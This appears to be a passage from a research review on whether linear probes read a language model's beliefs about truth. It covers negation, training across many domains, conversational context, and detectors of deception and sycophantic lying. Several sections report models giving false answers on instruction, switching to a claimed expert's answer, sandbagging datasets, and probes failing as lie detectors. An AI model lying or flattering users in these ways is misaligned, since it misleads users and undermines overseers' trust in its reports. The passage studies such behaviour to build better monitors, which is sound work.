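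The gain on free answers was modest. Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions were right 55% of the time, and the answers the probe accepted were right 64% of the time. The probe accepted 80% of all the answers, which implies that it accepted about 93% of the right ones and about 65% of the wrong ones.

A much smaller model shows the early stage of the pattern in the middle of the network. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, tested the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts held out of training. At layer 14, the truth direction for affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.954 on negated statements. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415, so $t_P$ would be about one and a half times as long as $t_G$ if the two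 differences were equally long.

Vicidomini also looked for the dominant direction in the differences between true and false sentences of both polarities, without using labels for which sentences were negated. This direction matched $t_P$ with a cosine of 0.959. The match adds little independent evidence that the model has a special direction for polarity, because it largely follows from the negative cosine. When two differences point in partly opposite directions, the single line that best fits both runs close to $a - b$, which is the direction of $t_P$.

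Training can change the sign even in models of ordinary size. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested base models, which have learned only to continue text, and the same models after supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train them on examples of good responses. The paper measures separation by $d'$, the gap between the average scores of true and false statements divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, the AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$.

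Two thirds of the way through the network, probes trained on simple statements tended to rank false negated geographic statements above true ones in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, with $d'$ of −1.28 and −1.43 (AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16). After fine-tuning, $d'$ was +0.69 and +3.05 (AUROCs of about 0.69 and 0.98). Yet *Represented but misread* also reports that probes could decode the truth of every negated statement from the base models' activations. The direction learned from simple statements instead tracked whether the city and country belonged together.

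This may also explain why Levinstein and Herrmann found reversals on negated facts even in the last layer of LLaMA 30b. The shift between layers does not explain these reversals, because they occur well past the depth at which $t_G$ becomes dominant in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. LLaMA 30b was an early base model, and in such models the truth of the bare claim may remain the stronger signal through more layers. However, in LLaMA-2-13B, also a base model, Marks and Tegmark found that the directions for city statements and their negations align in later layers.

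The base models' own answers give some reason to doubt that these probes failed. When *Represented but misread* had the models judge the negated statements, the Apertus base model also tended to rank them backwards ($d'$ of −0.88), and the OLMo 2 base model's answers were only weakly correct (0.80). A probe that ignores "not" may therefore accurately reflect a model that ignores it too, although the paper did not test whether the probe and the answers were wrong on the same statements.

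Current models still make related mistakes. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models repeat the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases when a question is negated, for instance replying "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?". Yoon and colleagues trace this to a mechanism that suppresses the original answer, sometimes too weakly, instead of using it to work out what to exclude. Answering such a question is a different task from judging a statement, but the finding is a reason to check how a model handles a negated sentence before blaming the probe for a wrong reading.

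## The second reply: training on many domains at once

Adding negated statements to a probe's training data cancels the component that reverses under negation. The same method should work for any domain-specific component, as long as the training data cover enough domains. Take the earlier example, where the true-false difference in domain $i$ is $g + s_i$ ($g$ has length 1 and each $s_i$ length 2), and let all these components be at right angles, with the same noise as before. A difference-of-means probe trained on $n$ such domains points along $n g + s_1 + \dots + s_n$, which has length $\sqrt{n^2+4n}$. In a domain outside the training data, only the shared component contributes to the gap between the average scores of true and false statements:

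$$\text{gap} = \frac{n}{\sqrt{n^2+4n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4/n}}.$$

| Training domains | AUROC on a training domain | AUROC on a new domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Probe along $g$ itself | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Training on more domains brings the probe's direction closer to $g$. The probe does slightly worse on the training domains, because it relies less on what is specific to each, but it does much better on new ones. Adding more statements from the same domains would hardly help, since the probe would only learn the same domain-specific components more precisely.

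### Forty-one datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tried this on three older models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. (The hyperplane is the flat boundary, perpendicular to the truth direction, where a linear probe's classification changes.) They began with a probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which many people give the same wrong answer. In LLaMA2-7b-chat, logistic regression classified 82% of unseen TruthfulQA answers correctly but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, and difference of means averaged 51%. Chance is 50%, and the model itself got 63% when asked whether each answer was right. One possible reason is that TruthfulQA's false answers are popular by design, so a probe can do well there by treating popular answers as false, which doesn't help on other datasets.

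Liu and colleagues then sorted 49 datasets into 17 tasks, such as checking facts, spotting paraphrases and judging the sentiment of reviews. They trained on 41 datasets from 14 of the tasks and tested on the other three tasks: short-answer questions, summaries, and endings for sentences or stories. Their probe uses the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention mechanism. They selected the heads by training a separate probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads and keeping the best one or two for each training dataset. Average accuracy on the three unseen tasks was as follows.

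| Method | LLaMA2-7b-chat | LLaMA2-13b-chat | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 70% | 74% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 69% | 73% | 72% |
| Model's own judgement | 65% | 73% | 59% |
| Probability of the answer's text | 61% | 66% | 64% |

In LLaMA2-7b-chat, a logistic regression probe whose training data included the test datasets reached 79%. The probe trained without those tasks therefore achieved about two thirds of that probe's improvement over chance. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. Both findings are expected if joint training works by cancelling domain-specific components.

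Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA2-7b-chat to judge correctness. The probes they had trained on the original model were more accurate on the fine-tuned one, reaching 74% to 75% without retraining. The fine-tuning apparently strengthened a signal that the probes already detected.

Two of the eight test datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, were not entirely new, because the training tasks included versions of them in which GPT-4 had rewritten the short answers as full sentences. Without these two, the difference-of-means probe still does better than the model's own judgement in LLaMA2-7b-chat, averaging 72% compared with 65%.

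A more serious worry is that the probe could have learned to recognize GPT-4's style, since GPT-4 wrote many of the false answers in the training data and the test summaries. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the probe also got 83% on SciQ, a set of science questions whose wrong answers are included in the dataset.

It is less clear that the shared signal is truth. The probe scored 73% on Story Cloze, where the task is to pick the right ending for a short story. The right ending fits the story better than the wrong one, but it isn't true. A direction that tracked whether a text fits the preceding text would do well on this task and on many questions and summaries.

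### Five kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues used a more carefully controlled collection of statements and a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They covered five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, where the model's reply says whether a described action is wrong

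They added two datasets of lies. In one, the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. In the other, which they call expectation-inverted, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as the lie. Three more datasets, taken from earlier research on deception, cover insider trading, role-play and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
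|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | The same domain | Above 0.95 |
| One of the five kinds of truth | The other four | High |
| One of the five kinds of truth | The three deception datasets | Mixed |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Agreeing with a user; expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | About as good as the best single-domain probe |

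Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain truth directions at every level of generality, from those that work in all domains to those that work in only one. They call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. On their view, a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these directions, and poor transfer reflects "incomplete recovery of general direction, not its absence". Their evidence is the joint probe's success.

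The transfer between the five kinds of truth is better evidence of a shared component, because the probe was not trained on the domain it was tested on. Some of the transfer may come from how the datasets were built. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the statements for four of the five kinds and made some of the false ones by adding "not" to true ones, so "not" is more common in the false statements in these four datasets. The ethical statements are a stronger test, because they come from an older dataset and have a different format.

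### Why success on the training domains is not enough

Like the average of two unrelated codes for affirmative and negated sentences, a joint probe can succeed even if its training domains have nothing in common. Suppose that the true-false differences in two domains, $a$ and $b$, are at right angles, each with length 2 and noise of 0.5. A probe trained on either domain scores 0.5 on the other. A probe along $a+b$ has a gap of

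$$\frac{a\cdot(a+b)}{|a+b|} = \frac{4}{2\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.41$$

in the first domain, and the same gap in the second. This gives an AUROC of 0.98 in both, but in a third domain whose difference is at right angles to $a$ and $b$, the probe scores 0.5.

The sum $a+b$ works as a probe direction even when the two codes partly conflict. If the cosine between $a$ and $b$ is −0.2, a probe trained on one domain scores 0.29 on the other, but a probe along $a+b$ scores 0.96 on both. The score of 0.29 is close to what Ying and colleagues found when they transferred the expectation-inverted probe to the five kinds of truth.

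Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe by five-fold cross-validation. They split the data into five parts and tested the probe on each part after training it on the other four. The test statements were new to the probe, but they always came from domains in its training data. The probe could therefore have succeeded by using either a component shared across domains or a sum of unrelated components. These two explanations make different predictions only for a domain outside the training data.

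To do well on the expectation-inverted data, the joint probe has to rank false statements above true ones, which is the reverse of what it has to do for the five kinds of truth. A direction that tracked the model's beliefs could do both only if the instruction to be dishonest had reversed those beliefs. The joint probe may instead partly track whether a reply does what the user asked for, which fits the labels in both cases.

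Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that the general directions may be "superpositions of domain-specific ones". They offer this to explain why pushing activations along a general direction did not improve the model's answers, while pushing them along most domain-specific directions did. If the general directions are only such sums, the model has no general truth signal that single-domain probes could have missed, and the reply to the critics is much weaker.

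### Several general directions at right angles

Ying and colleagues looked for further directions by erasing the ones they had already found. The method, iterative nullspace projection, works in stages.

1. Train a linear probe on all domains together and scale its direction $w$ to length 1.
2. Remove everything that lies along this direction from each activation: $h' = h - (w\cdot h)\,w$.
3. Train a new probe on what remains. Its direction is at right angles to the first.
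4. After five rounds, do the same with smaller groups of domains, such as the definitional, empirical and fictional statements.
5. Finally, do the same with each domain separately.

The five directions from the first stage all worked well across domains. The accuracy of the first ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. The directions from the last stage classified their own domain well but were mostly near chance elsewhere. (The main text and the appendix disagree about how many directions Ying and colleagues removed in between.)

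These last directions may reflect quirks of individual datasets rather than separate codes for truth. Any quirk that happened to separate a dataset's true statements from its false ones would produce the same pattern, and the early rounds would not remove it because it does not help in other domains.

If there are five general directions, it is unclear which of them is the belief representation. We can't tell from the order in which the probes found them, because that order reflects how easy each direction was to learn from these particular datasets. Adding some of the directions together would probably give another probe that works in every domain, so we have no reason to single out these five.

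One answer is that all five read the same variable. Suppose a model stores a single true-or-false variable, and the value "true" raises two coordinates of the activation by 2 each. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The best linear probe points along (4, 1), relying mostly on the less noisy coordinate, and has an AUROC of 0.999. After that direction is removed, a second probe at right angles to it, along (−1, 4), still reads the same variable with an AUROC of 0.85.

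Alternatively, the directions may track different properties, such as truth, familiarity and what most people would say, that coincide in the training data. The accuracies that Ying and colleagues report cannot distinguish between these explanations, but testing the directions on statements the model is wrong about could. For example, if a model wrongly believes that the capital of Connecticut is New Haven, five directions that track its beliefs should all mark that claim as true. If they disagree, at most some of them track the belief, and only then would researchers need to find out which ones the model uses.

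### Erasing one kind of truth

To look for directions shared by some domains but not others, Ying and colleagues used a second method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). Let $\delta$ be the average true activation in one domain minus the average false one, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. For a true-or-false label, LEACE replaces each activation with

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta.$$

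The fraction measures how far the activation lies towards "true" along the direction used by linear discriminant analysis, and LEACE subtracts that multiple of $\delta$. Afterwards, true and false statements in the domain have the same average activation, so a linear probe can't learn to tell them apart. In the example with two coordinates, LEACE erases the verdict in one step, while iterative projection needs two. The number of directions that iterative projection finds is therefore a poor guide to how many truth variables a model has.

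Ying and colleagues erased one of the five kinds of truth in this way, then retrained probes on every domain. The probe for the erased domain fell to chance. The other probes still did almost perfectly on their own domains, but they now transferred well between some domains and failed completely between others.

The five kinds of truth therefore do not all share the same direction, since erasing it in one domain would have erased it in all of them. The results also do not fit a model with one shared component plus unrelated specific ones. In the $g + s_i$ example, erasing the truth signal of one domain lowers transfer between any two of the others only from 0.74 to 0.70. In the results, transfer instead fails completely for some pairs but not others, which suggests that certain domains share components that the rest lack.

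In an appendix, Ying and colleagues fit a model that divides the truth signal among all the groups of domains that might share part of it. The model assigns the most signal to groups of three to six domains. They conclude that transfer fails for some pairs because the directions are "structurally patchwork", and not simply because the training data lacked diversity. This is hard to reconcile with their main claim that the probes missed a general direction.

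However, the model is based on the assumption that erasing one domain removes every component it shares with other domains. LEACE removes much less, because it erases only one dimension for a true-or-false label. In the $g + s_i$ example, erasing one domain leaves 80% of $g$ in each of the others. The surviving transfer would be counted as coming from components that exclude the erased domain, even though it comes from $g$, which all domains share. So the fit may understate how much is common to every domain.

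### Tests on domains left out of training

Liu and colleagues' result is the clearest success on tasks left out of the joint training data. Probes have mostly done worse when tested on whether a model's own answers are correct. Azizian and colleagues' probes, trained on six tasks, fell well short on the seventh, and they cite earlier probes that failed on a third task after training on two. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) trained Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe on three datasets and tested it on a fourth, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe's macro-F1 score was 74 on TriviaQA, 67 on HaluEval, 66 on Natural Questions and 56 on the MMLU exam questions. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and random guessing scores about 50 on balanced data.

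These scores are not strong evidence against a shared component, though they are disappointing for anyone who wants a reliable detector. In the $g + s_i$ example, a probe trained on six domains scores 0.86 on a seventh, compared with 0.999 for a probe trained on the seventh itself. If four of the six domains have one specific component in common and the other two have another, the score falls to 0.78. Azizian and colleagues' tasks are grouped roughly like this when the biology questions are left out. With so few domains, we should therefore expect a large shortfall even if every domain contains the shared component.

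A score at chance would be stronger evidence. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that every method it considered did no better than random guessing on new kinds of data. But it used broad definitions of hallucination, which can include claims that a supplied document does not support, even if they are true. It leaves open whether detectors restricted to untruthful answers would do better.

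In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue against a universal detector of deception. They trained many probes on Gemma 2 9B, each with a different pair of instructions to be honest or dishonest, and tested them on ten datasets. A standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen using a small validation sample, reached 0.721. Picking the best specialized probe for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797.

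Some of that last gain comes from choosing the best probe after seeing the results. More importantly, Natarajan and colleagues compared probes that each used one pair of instructions and did not train a single probe on many kinds of deception. No probe in their collection suited every dataset, but joint training might have produced one that did. They also conclude that their probes detect the intention to deceive, which a model could represent separately from what it believes.

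Ying and colleagues come closest to leaving out a domain when they train probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and test them on cases where the model gave in to a user. These probes scored only 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat model. Probes trained on one of the four kinds of statement already transfer well to the others, so training on all four adds little variety, and the probe may keep components that the four share but the new domain lacks.

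Variety within a single dataset can also matter. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes trained on word definitions, which cover many topics, transferred better to other datasets than probes trained on the locations of cities.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the strongest recent results in *Telling FIBS*. Their probes, trained on 28 families of falsehoods, detected sabotage and lies in settings outside the training data. But the team usually adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" before reading the activations, some of the probes are non-linear, and the model's own answer to the question is often nearly as good a detector. The question itself may help make the activations more alike across domains. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on two-step sums transferred poorly to city statements when the model only read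 them, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt asked whether each statement was correct.

A joint probe can perform well on a new domain even if no single component is common to all domains. For example, five of ten training domains might share a component $g_1$ and the other five a different component $g_2$, both of length 1, with specific components and noise as before. A joint probe would then score 0.77 on a new domain that contains $g_1$. Leaving out one domain at a time would not reveal the two groups, because the rest of the omitted domain's group would still be in the training data. Training a probe only on the $g_2$ group would reveal them, because it would score 0.5 on any domain from the $g_1$ group.

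A stricter test would therefore leave out a whole family of related domains. Counting and multi-step arithmetic are good candidates, because Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simpler statements failed on them. The five-city lists would be especially useful, since they contain a signal that the two-city probe missed. If a probe trained on many kinds of statement, but none involving numbers, scored close to the attainable 0.82 on these lists, the earlier failure would look like a fault in the probe. If its score stayed near the two-city probe's 0.57 however many other domains were added to the training data, the case for a separate code would be much stronger.

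## When context changes the verdict: a new belief or a new code?

Earlier messages in a conversation can change how a probe classifies the same sentence. If a probe marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true at the start of a conversation and as false twenty messages later, at least three things could have happened.

The model's belief may have changed, perhaps because the user pasted in a news report that the French government had moved to Lyon. In that case, the probe's reading for "The French parliament sits in Paris" should fall too, the reading for "Seven is larger than two" should stay the same, and a more reliable report should have a larger effect.

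Alternatively, the code may have changed, so that the model still takes Paris to be the capital but stores this along another direction or at another token. The old probe should then also fail on statements unrelated to the conversation. A new probe, trained on those statements within the same conversation, should still mark "Paris is the capital of France" as true.

Or the probe may have been tracking something other than belief all along, such as the answer the user expects. Users normally expect true answers, so the expected answer normally matches the one the model believes. But if a user asks for false answers, a probe that tracks the expected answer will reverse its verdicts on every subject, even though the user has given no evidence about any of them.

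Two probes can be compared fairly only if their labels mean the same thing. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for each of sixteen models to separate true statements from everything else, including meaningless claims about invented places ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates") and claims about well-known fictional ones. They then relabelled one of these groups as true and retrained the probe. Relabelling the meaningless claims reversed up to 40% of the probe's judgements, while relabelling the fictional ones reversed at most 8.2%. This suggests that models separate familiar fiction from fact more cleanly than they separate meaningless claims from fact. But the models' activations did not change, so the reversals are not evidence that any model's beliefs are unstable.

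### What a premise should do to a conclusion

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed premises before the statement that the probe reads. One of their datasets describes pictures that the model cannot see, with premises such as "Four children are playing in some water" and conclusions such as "The children are wet". The other uses school science questions. For example, one prompt states that New York is in the northern hemisphere and has its winter in December, then proposes June as the month with the shortest days. They asserted or denied each premise by ending it with "is correct" or "is incorrect".

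They set out what a consistent reader should do:

- A premise that supports the conclusion should not lower its probability, and a premise that contradicts it should not raise it.
- An unrelated premise, or a string of random characters, should make no difference.
- A reader who takes the text at its word should not become more confident in a conclusion when the text denies a premise that supports it. A reader who relies on her own view of the premise should reach the same probability whether the text asserts or denies it.

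The table gives average probabilities for Llama-2-7B. The probe is a logistic regression trained on statements without premises. The model's own answer is the probability it gave to "correct" rather than "incorrect". With no premise, all the averages were about 0.5.

| | Science, premises support | Science, premises contradict | Pictures, premise supports | Pictures, premise contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
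| Probe, premise asserted | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Probe, premise denied | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Model's answer, premise asserted | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Model's answer, premise denied | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

The probe was trained without premises, yet asserted premises moved its readings in the right direction on both datasets. We would expect this if the premises changed the model's belief but not the code that represents it.

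Denied premises are harder to interpret. On the science questions, the reading of 0.59 lies between what the two kinds of reader would give, so the model may be combining the text with prior information about New York. But the text is its only source of information about the pictures. Denying that children are playing in water should not make it more likely that they are wet, yet the denial raised the probe's reading slightly more than the assertion did.

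Schouten and colleagues suspect a known flaw in the picture dataset, whose labels a classifier can often guess from the conclusion alone. That flaw can't fully explain the pattern, because the model's own answers show it too and did not depend on training with those labels. More likely, the model itself mishandles the denial, especially since Bao and colleagues' probes failed on negation for every topic in this model.

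Irrelevant text also had a large effect. On the science questions, random characters in place of the premises moved the probe's readings 1.04 times as far as the real premises did, and unrelated premises moved them 0.90 times as far. For the model's own answers, the ratios were 0.96 and 0.90. These ratios ignore the direction of each change, so they may reflect random fluctuation rather than a consistent bias. Training a probe on text that included premises reduced the probe's ratios to 0.52 and 0.58.

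Schouten and colleagues also moved the activations of asserted premises in Llama-2-13B towards "false". Conclusions that those premises supported became less probable, by about ten percentage points at most, while conclusions that they contradicted became more probable. If attention had only copied the altered vector to the later sentence, both kinds of conclusion should have moved towards "false". The opposite movements suggest that the model used the premise's position along this direction to draw an inference.

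### Questions and small talk

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on bare statements and on the same statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". For simple statements about cities, the two truth directions were almost orthogonal. The question gives no evidence about where a city is, so something other than new evidence must explain any effect it has on a probe.

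Much of this rotation comes from the cue. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those for bare statements. When they kept the cue but replaced the question with "Green table running bright", the directions still differed from the bare ones in most layers, but by less. With the cue, the probe reads the last token before the model replies, where the activation has to help choose the reply. Without it, the probe reads the full stop of a sentence that calls for no reply. So the code differs between the two positions, but this doesn't show that the model's belief about Paris changed.

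Probes transferred between the two prompts better than you would expect from the angles. Probes trained on city statements without a prompt did much worse on the prompted versions, but only in certain layers. Probes for sums were more robust.

The question also improved transfer from sums to cities, especially for two-step sums, but the nonsense sentence did not. In the Gemma models, the gain was clearest for probes trained on the counting statements. A model may represent the truth of a sum and the truth of a sentence about Paris differently when it only reads them, but convert both to a common representation when it has to judge them.

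That common verdict could be the model's assessment of the statement or just the "yes" it is about to output. The direction is not tied to one word, because prompts that call for "True" or "False" produced directions similar to those from prompts that call for "Yes" or "No". But in all of these prompts, a true statement calls for an affirmative answer. Asking "Is the following incorrect?" would separate the two possibilities, since a true statement would then call for "no".

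In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) report a different failure. They embedded true and false statements in short conversations, using two 8-billion-parameter models. Probes trained on plain statements worked well when the conversation ended with the statement in question, but very poorly when unrelated small talk followed it. A shifted threshold was not the cause, because they had centred the activations for each format and topic.

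Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the small talk that follows the original statement cannot change the activation at the statement's last token. A probe reading that token would give the same score with or without the small talk. The tested probes instead read the last token of the whole conversation, where a record of whether an earlier claim was true would have been of little use to the model.

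Adding a fixed closing phrase that asked the model to consider truth and lies in the conversation largely restored transfer. A control phrase that asked it to count letters also helped, but less. So part of the gain came from giving every conversation the same ending, and the rest presumably came from making the model represent its verdict at the token the probe reads.

### Instructions to answer falsely

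To separate truth from the expected answer, researchers can tell a model to give false answers. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* asked models to judge statements as "True" or "False" under an honest, a neutral or a dishonest instruction. On simple affirmative statements, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 97% under the honest instruction to 10% under the dishonest one. (Not every model complied. Mistral-7B's accuracy only fell from 96% to 92%.)

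Linear probes could predict the model's output under all three instructions. The paper infers that the factual signal survives and that later layers reverse the answer. Ying and colleagues cite the same work as showing that probes track the instructed output instead of the truth. Both interpretations fit the data because the paper trained a separate probe for each instruction. If the model reverses 90% of its answers, a truth probe with its sign flipped will predict the output with about 90% accuracy, and so might a probe for the planned answer. To distinguish the two, one would have to apply the probe from the honest condition unchanged to the dishonest one and check whether its predictions still match the truth or reverse with the planned answer.

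The paper also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features, and found that the features' average values under honest and dishonest instructions diverged sharply in layers 10 to 16. Because these averages pool true and false statements, the divergence may show only that the activations encode which instruction the model received.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each possible answer already filled in. They read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" and trained a probe to pick out the factual answer. They then told the model that it was opposite day. The probe's separation of factual and non-factual answers shrank after this instruction and reversed after two examples of opposite answers. The prompts contained no new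 evidence about science, so the probe had been at least partly tracking which answer was appropriate in the conversation.

Lampinen and colleagues next trained a probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, always labelling the factual answer as factual. This should cancel the component for the appropriate answer, just as adding negated statements cancels the component that reverses under negation. The new probe's readings for basic science questions also remained roughly stable in long conversations it was not trained on. The information about truth was therefore still present under the opposite-day instruction, and the original probe had mixed it with something else.

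The same mixture could explain Ying and colleagues' second hard case, the expectation-inverted data. They put Azaria and Mitchell's statements after the prompt to pretend to be dishonest, and labelled the true ones as lies. This is an odd use of the word, since someone who says that Paris is in France after being asked to pretend otherwise is being uncooperative but isn't lying.

With the labels reversed, a probe that detects only truth should score near 0, and one that detects only the answer the user expects should score near 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55. If the true-false difference on ordinary statements is $g + e$, where $g$ represents truth and $e$ represents the expected answer, then the pretence changes it to $g - e$. As with negation, a difference-of-means probe would then score 0.5 if $g$ and $e$ were equally long.

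In the other direction, a probe trained on the expectation-inverted data scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. Reversing its sign would give 0.72, so the direction that separates true from false statements under the pretence still partly separates them outside it. The score of 0.28 rules out a truth code that simply reverses when the model pretends, because such a code would have scored near 1. Training on both contexts with truth labels, as Lampinen and colleagues did, should isolate $g$, whereas the reversed labels push Ying and colleagues' joint probe towards $e$.

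### When an expert disagrees

Their other hard case, sycophantic lying, is more difficult to judge because the user supplies evidence. Ying and colleagues first asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct multiple-choice exam questions in 25 scientific, medical and technical subjects. They then repeated each question with a message from a user who claimed to have a doctorate and named the answer they believed was right. When the model switched to the user's answer, the researchers labelled the new answer a lie. In the honest counterpart, the same user endorsed the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting agreement.

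Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on these data. But is a changed answer a lie? Suppose the model gives 80% to answer A and divides the rest equally between B, C and D. A user who is right 90% of the time, and whose errors fall equally on the other answers, chooses D. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of D should rise to

$$\frac{0.067 \times 0.9}{0.067 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.033 + 2 \times 0.067 \times 0.033} \approx 0.66,$$

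while A falls to about 0.29. The model should now answer D, and it would be sincere. With an expert this reliable, it should keep its original answer only if its confidence had been above 90%.

The model changed its answer to match the user's opinion on 8.5% of questions, and did so less often when it had been more confident. We would expect this if it treated the opinion as evidence, but a constant bias toward pleasing the user would produce the same pattern, because it would change the answers that were most nearly tied. Ying and colleagues found similar results when they kept only cases where the model's original confidence was above 50%, or only those where its original answer was right. But neither filter removes cases where a reasonable person would defer to an expert.

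Sincere changes would make a good belief probe look bad, because it would mark the new answers as believed when they are labeled as lies. If a fraction $f$ of the supposed lies are sincere, and the probe does not separate these from the honest answers, even a perfect belief probe has an AUROC of only $1 - f/2$. Probes trained on four kinds of truth in this model score 0.62, which is what a perfect probe would score if 76% of the changed answers were sincere.

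A probe trained on the sycophancy data itself scored above 0.95, so the activations do distinguish a changed answer from an original one. This doesn't settle whether the model was lying, because a person who accepts an expert's correction may also remember what she thought before.

Ying and colleagues also compared base and chat models. Probes trained on the four kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter base Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. They conclude that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of truth, and suggest that this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. In two Qwen models, the difference appeared only under stronger regularization, a penalty on large probe weights, so it depends partly on how one fits the probe.

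A change in how models treat testimony would also lower the scores. Schouten and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-7B and found that, in the later layers, the tuned version responded more strongly to whether the text asserted or denied a premise. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment. If chat models are more inclined to believe their users, more of their changed answers will reflect changed beliefs, and a belief probe will score lower even though the model still encodes belief in the same way.

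Varying the evidence separately from the user's wishes would help decide between these accounts. For example, the user could admit to knowing nothing about the subject but hope the answer is D, which expresses a wish without giving any evidence for D. The existing data might also help, because the questions cover chemistry and econometrics but none of the four invented experts is a chemist or an economist. If the model treats the expert's opinion as evidence, it should defer to the professor of physics more often on physics questions than on econometrics questions.

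### Over a long conversation

Lampinen and colleagues applied their opposite-day-resistant probe to Gemma 3 27B during longer conversations. In one, the assistant discusses whether it is conscious. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. At various points, they asked basic factual questions and questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

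The probe's readings stayed roughly the same for the basic questions but reversed for the related ones, so that it marked the factual answers as non-factual. The model's own answers changed in a similar way. After the chakras conversation, it still got 95% of the basic questions right, but its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0%.

A new code would not easily explain such a selective change, because the same probe still worked on other subjects. The reversals appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as the probe could reliably detect factuality, and persisted in later layers. They were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little.

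A change of belief would be selective in this way, but Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe the model as playing a role. Some of their evidence fits both accounts. Replayed conversations that the model had not written had much the same effect as a live one, which fits a change of belief because a reader would see the same claims either way. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, which also fits, since sensible readers don't revise their beliefs because of stories they know are fiction.

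Their best evidence comes from a debate between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the probe's readings moved back and forth with the speaker. A person listening to a good debate might waver, but her opinion would not normally change every time the speaker did.

These results suggest that the probe tracks what the current character sincerely believes. Someone playing opposite day doesn't believe her own answers, so a direction that tracks sincere belief would survive training on opposite-day prompts. A character who believes in chakras does mean what it says, so the probe's readings would reverse. On this account, the same decoding rule works throughout the conversation, but the character whose beliefs it decodes changes.

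We then don't know whether the model still represents the facts while playing the character. A new probe trained on the basic questions inside the chakras conversation might not detect this, because the character's answers to those questions match the facts. The training data would need characters who are wrong about many different subjects, with labels that follow the facts. If a probe trained on such data still marked the claims about chakras as false after the conversation, the model would have changed its role while still representing which claims are true.

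## Whether the model uses one truth signal

A truth direction meets the use condition only if the model relies on it when generating text. Researchers test this by changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

### What an intervention does

In an intervention, the researcher changes the model's activation at a chosen layer and token, lets the later layers run as usual, and compares the output with what the model would otherwise have written. The researcher may add a direction to the activation (steering), remove a direction from it, or replace it with an activation from another prompt (patching).

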